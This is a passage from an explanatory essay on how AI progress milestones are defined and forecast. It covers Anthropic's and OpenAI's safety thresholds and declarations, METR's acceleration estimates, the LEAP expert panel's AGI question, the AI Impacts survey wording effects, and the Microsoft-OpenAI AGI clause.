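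Doubling the rate of progress squares the gain made in a year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold increase in scale. At twice the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. Yet its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, which might have been biased for or against Claude models.

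Even an accurate index would not measure the pace of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be at most 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. But Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, so the actual speedup could be greater. The index alone therefore would not prove whether the threshold had been met.

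Other measures gave very different figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR. Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The gap may arise because people overestimate how much AI helps them, and because faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

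METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its best estimate was just below the threshold of two, but the interval around it included two, so the conclusion again depended on whether the burden was to show that the threshold had been crossed or that it had not.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and judges the threshold unmet |
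| November 5 | METR estimates a factor of 1.9 |
| November 9 | Anthropic considers that its model Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic declares that the company has met the threshold |

The September estimate comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The August and later Anthropic statements come from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article that was written with a bot and quotes Anthropic's documents. Anthropic made its declaration in a filing with the US financial regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic said it based the determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

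The two November statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's pace. Under the words "or expect", Anthropic can also use a forecast to decide whether its threshold has been met. This is reasonable because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But in the filing Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

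Outside reviewers had more information, though they could not share all of it. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. The public statement of "less than a factor of 2" was accurate but gave little idea of how close the figure was to 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November investigation that the company had already crossed it.

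According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up their work too.

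On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### How the companies rewrote the thresholds

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two in April 2025 because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Mowshowitz's critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the lower levels had helped readers compare models not yet dangerous enough to need special safeguards. With only two levels left, a model's progress towards High is harder to see.

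OpenAI also made some wording more precise. Its 2023 definition of catastrophe included the death or severe harm of "many individuals", while its 2025 definition of severe harm specifies thousands. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because persuasion did not meet the new definition and, in OpenAI's view, called for solutions across society. Mowshowitz agreed that society had to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure but criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

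In April 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework again before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still working on the revision, although it had already decided that Astra might have reached that level. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

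Anthropic has revised its policy more often. It published version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and the fourth update since then, version 3.4, took effect on July 8. Its thresholds for AI research have also changed. In March 2025, it had one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. By July 2026, a model could meet the threshold by replacing people only if it could replace the entire research staff.

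Version 3.0 also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. Nathan Calvin, whose objections appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, saw this as abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risks. The disagreement is about what a company should do after it crosses a threshold, but it also bears on whether the company will declare the crossing, since admitting it does less harm to the company if it no longer has to stop.

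InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on shared capability limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would replace words such as "meaningful" with a number. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from reasoning step by step. Those gains could make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

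### Forecasting a declaration

To forecast when AI will become dangerous, a question writer might use a proxy: whether a company has declared that its model reached a safety threshold. The declaration is easy to check, but the forecast then also depends on how the company applies and announces its thresholds. Three invented questions illustrate the problems this can cause.

The question "Will OpenAI designate a model Critical in cybersecurity by August 31, 2026?" would have resolved No because the designation came one day after the deadline. If the question had counted a statement that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, it would have resolved Yes more than three weeks earlier. Astra's abilities may not have changed between the two dates.

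Someone resolving a forecasting question on whether Anthropic had met its AI research threshold by November 12 would have answered Yes after reading the financial filing, but No after checking only Anthropic's newsroom, its policy page and the system card for Mythos 5.2. Zinner found no separate announcement in the newsroom or on the policy page, and the system card said that model had not met the threshold. Companies may have more reason to disclose a risk to investors, who can sue over omissions, than to announce it elsewhere.

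The third question, written in 2024, is whether OpenAI will rate a model High for persuasion by the end of 2025. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the resolver would have to answer No or annul the question. Neither outcome would be evidence of how persuasive the models had become.

Precaution adds another complication. Suppose that a model has a 40% chance of reaching a threshold by the deadline. If it does, the company will declare this 70% of the time. If it doesn't, the company will still apply the label 30% of the time because it cannot rule the capability out. The probability of a declaration is

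$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.46$$

In about 39% of the cases that resolved Yes, the model would not have reached the threshold. The company could demand stronger evidence, so that it wrongly declared the threshold reached for 5% of the models below it instead of 30%. If it did so without missing any more models that had reached the threshold, the forecast should fall from 46% to 31%, even if expected AI progress stayed the same.

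## Letting experts decide: surveys and panels

A company that decides whether its own model has reached a threshold has a stake in the result. Outside experts usually have less to gain, and some writers of forecasting questions use expert opinion as the criterion. The resolver of such a question counts how many experts agree that AI has reached the threshold, rather than running a test.

### A majority vote on AGI

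The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, it asked its panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

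The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming a majority did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to misquote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that date applies only if the vote succeeds this century. For a forecaster who held all the experts' median views, the overall chance by 2050 would be

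$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

and the chance by 2065 would be 0.60, so the even-odds date would be in the late 2050s. Metaculus forecasters expect their own stricter version of general AI in 2032, but they are different people answering a question with different rules.

A footnote in the institute's summary gives a second definition, under which the system must beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is harder to meet in one respect, because the top is above the 90th percentile, and easier in another, because the system could fail in a few occupations. Panellists who remembered different definitions could vote differently on the same system.

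The question's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on any particular test. When the Loebner contest ended, two Metaculus questions lost their source, but panellists in 2050 could use whatever evidence existed by then. They could also vote No on a system that passed every benchmark but still did poor work. The fixed 2025 baseline also keeps the human standard from rising as professionals get better AI tools.

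A test based on expert opinion is also clearer when it specifies what share of experts must agree. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* reports a survey that asked whether there would be "scientific consensus" by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the respondents, 45% thought this likely and 49% unlikely. But "consensus" could mean anything from a bare majority to near-unanimity, so two people with the same view of AI could give opposite answers.

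### Who gets a vote

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and let invitees recommend others. The people who took part differed from those invited. In the first survey, 28% of participants either had ties to effective altruism, a movement about how best to improve the world, or focused on AI safety in their work, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees.

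Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some people's answers more weight, which barely changed the results. The makeup of the panel could matter more in a close vote. Suppose that 70% of panellists with ties to effective altruism say that AGI exists, and 45% of the others do. If the first group makes up 28% of the panel, 52% vote Yes and the question resolves. If it makes up 14%, only 48.5% vote Yes and the question does not resolve.

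The rules must also specify who counts as a panellist. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts in one place, but elsewhere their "complete panel" includes superforecasters and members of the public. The public expects slower progress on most questions, so a majority might form later if they are included.

The panel's membership will change. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, but Murphy and colleagues expect it to continue for many years. The experts in the first survey were 37 years old on average, so they would be about 62 in 2050 and 112 in 2100. Most of the people who might cast the deciding votes have not joined yet, and today's forecasters have to guess who they will be.

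Alexander's film market depends on one person's taste. A large panel reduces that problem, but only if its members don't all make the same mistake. Suppose AGI exists and each of 339 panellists independently has a 55% chance of recognising it. A majority would then recognise it about 97% of the time. If the panellists all took their opinion from the same few commentators, the majority's chance would be close to 55%.

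LEAP's experts have already changed their views together. In the summer of 2025, 38% of those who answered both surveys thought AI's most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months later, 53% did. They may have been responding sensibly to better models or following a fashion, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. Their reasons help a little, because people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons are less likely to share one mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found deep disagreements about reasons even among panellists whose forecasts pointed the same way.

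The question is also partly circular, because the panellists are forecasting their own future opinion. The definition limits this by giving them a criterion to apply instead of just the word "AGI". But nobody could personally check every non-physical occupation, so many panellists would probably rely on a general impression or on what other experts said.

### Forecasting the vote or forecasting AI

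An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people confuse a forecast of the panel's vote with a forecast of AI progress. It described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, but the institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

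As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out, this mixed up three quantities. One is the chance that progress will be rapid, another is the chance that the panel will mostly choose "rapid", and the third is the share of panellists who will choose it. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

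$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose that the 90% and 20% are shares of the panel instead of probabilities. The expected share is again 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. LEAP scores answers by squared error, which favours 36%, while absolute error would favour 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question.

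The institute corrected its report but defended the design. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could objectively score a direct forecast of it, but anyone could count a panel's votes. titotal agreed that this justified some questions about the panel, but wanted the institute to also ask what each expert believed. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish an expert who expects rapid progress from one who expects the panel to wrongly judge that progress was rapid.

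*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) separately objected that even the slow scenario described very fast progress. The survey offered no slower option, so respondents who chose "slow" may have held a much more sceptical view.

The 2026 question about AGI asks for a probability, so it avoids the confusion about shares. But its 80% is still a forecast of a vote, so it combines expectations about AI with expectations about the judges, as the price in Alexander's film market does.

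### Two definitions, 69 years apart

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its surveys collect only forecasts and do not use a later vote to settle them, but they show how strongly wording can affect an expert's answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

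Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

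| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the researchers surveyed predicted that full automation would become feasible 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. It should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation.

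Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differed, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job may have reminded people of obstacles they overlooked when asked about "every task".

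Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey's definition excludes deployment. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and people checked it. If the checkers missed this mistake, busy researchers filling in a questionnaire could easily have made it too.

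A second difference in wording moved the date under the same definition. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

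The survey's dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For respondents who were asked about fixed dates, the last date was usually about 2073, so the survey's figures for their views on 2116 are extrapolated from the fitted curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how such choices change the survey's results.

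A shift in the forecast date between two surveys is better evidence than either date alone, provided the wording stays the same. The wording changed in a 2019 follow-up, when other researchers altered the definition of high-level machine intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

### How would anyone know that AI could write a bestseller?

The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, including writing fiction that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list, creating a Top 40 pop song and producing a fake new song by a specific artist. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

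Under this definition, a lack of commercial interest can't delay a milestone, though it might delay the Atari test. But if no laboratory tries to write a bestseller, a resolver has to estimate what would have happened if one had tried. The judges of Marcus and Brundage's wager may have to make a similar estimate.

A real attempt might not settle it either, because book sales also depend on marketing and on curiosity about AI authorship. A publisher could reduce both effects by releasing AI-written novels under pen names and marketing them like its other books. However, most human-written novels never become bestsellers. Suppose 2% of the publisher's do, and the AI's novels are just as good. If the publisher released 50 AI novels, there would still be a 36% chance that none became a bestseller. It would need to release about 150 for a 95% chance of at least one bestseller.

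A Top 40 song has the same difficulty, along with the disputes about credit and eligibility that affected the Billboard question. The fake song is easier to test, because listeners can try to tell it from the artist's own work. As in a blind test of prize-calibre novels, the organisers would need unreleased human work for comparison and have to choose between expert and casual judges. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the fake song at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, so someone may soon want to check that forecast.

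AI may have met some milestones before the survey. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any they thought AI could already do. One task was to write a good high-school history essay, which many teachers would have said ChatGPT could do by October 2023. A future date for a task in the survey is therefore not evidence that AI cannot yet do it.

A panel could vote on these milestones, as LEAP's members are supposed to vote on AGI. AI researchers know what models can do, but they would not be the obvious choice for the panel because publishers and record producers know more about what sells.

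### The contract that needed a definition

Microsoft and OpenAI once gave an expert panel a decision that could have been worth billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is clear enough for a mission statement, but a court would want to know which work counts, how much of it, and who measures the performance.

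*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information about a more concrete definition of AGI in a 2023 agreement. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Accountants can measure profit, but the criterion was the ability to generate it, which depends on a business forecast that the companies could still have disputed. Profit is also a poor measure of general ability. A popular system with modest abilities might earn $100 billion over enough years, while competition could keep a much more capable system from earning that much.

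On October 28, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, OpenAI would no longer owe Microsoft a share of new revenue. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 in either case.

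OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had one to dispute it, which is a good argument for an independent panel. But the panel could only review a declaration after OpenAI made one. Microsoft's announcement did not identify the panellists or the test they would use. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how they would decide. In February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition and process were unchanged.

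Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms on April 27, 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer a panel, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

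The panel arrangement lasted six months, and OpenAI does not appear to have declared AGI in that time. Fixed dates suit a contract better, because both companies can plan around them and neither has to prove what a machine can do. But a forecasting question that depended on the panel's verdict would have been left with no way to resolve, as can also happen when a question depends on a test that disappears.

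### One threshold or several?

Some people object that there is no single level of ability at which AI becomes general. A model can be far better than most people at mathematics and worse than a child at something else, so the date of AGI depends on which weaknesses the definition counts. Scientific American adds that AI looks uneven partly because people use themselves as the standard. Human abilities are uneven too, since people reason flexibly but can store relatively little information. There is no obvious reason for a machine to match them all at about the same time.

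Definitions of AGI handle this unevenness differently. The Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every non-physical occupation, so a system that fails in even one doesn't qualify. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* instead uses an average across ten equally weighted groups of mental abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. A system counts as AGI if it scores above 95%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

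Because the score is an average, strengths can make up for a weakness. A system with full marks in nine groups would need only slightly more than 50% in the tenth to pass the threshold. Depending on the group, that weakness might hardly matter or might make the system useless for many jobs. The score shows progress below the threshold, which a vote on whether AGI exists can't. However, two systems that both score 58% could be good at different things.

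One reply to the objection is to forecast several specified capabilities rather than wait for a general one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued in 2020 that individual branches of AI could each transform society, and that a forecasting target needs to be specific enough to evaluate. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect signals rather than looking for one definitive measure. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A government could prepare for either event without deciding whether to call the system AGI.

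Specific questions can also be checked sooner. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons could be compared with new evidence before the survey had closed, while its AGI question could stay open for decades. But Sarma and colleagues found that people given the same information and definitions still disagree a great deal about when AI will meet those definitions, so better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement.

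Specific measures have problems too. LEAP's median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The survey gave 2% as the existing level, based on an early version of a study, but a later version implied about 4.1%. The forecast is therefore a ninefold increase from the first baseline but a little over fourfold from the second. Survey writers need to specify which source, and which version of it, they will use to resolve a question about work hours.

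Separate forecasts also can't show when machines will be able to do all desk jobs, because that depends, as with the Metaculus checklists, on how likely the capabilities are to arrive together.
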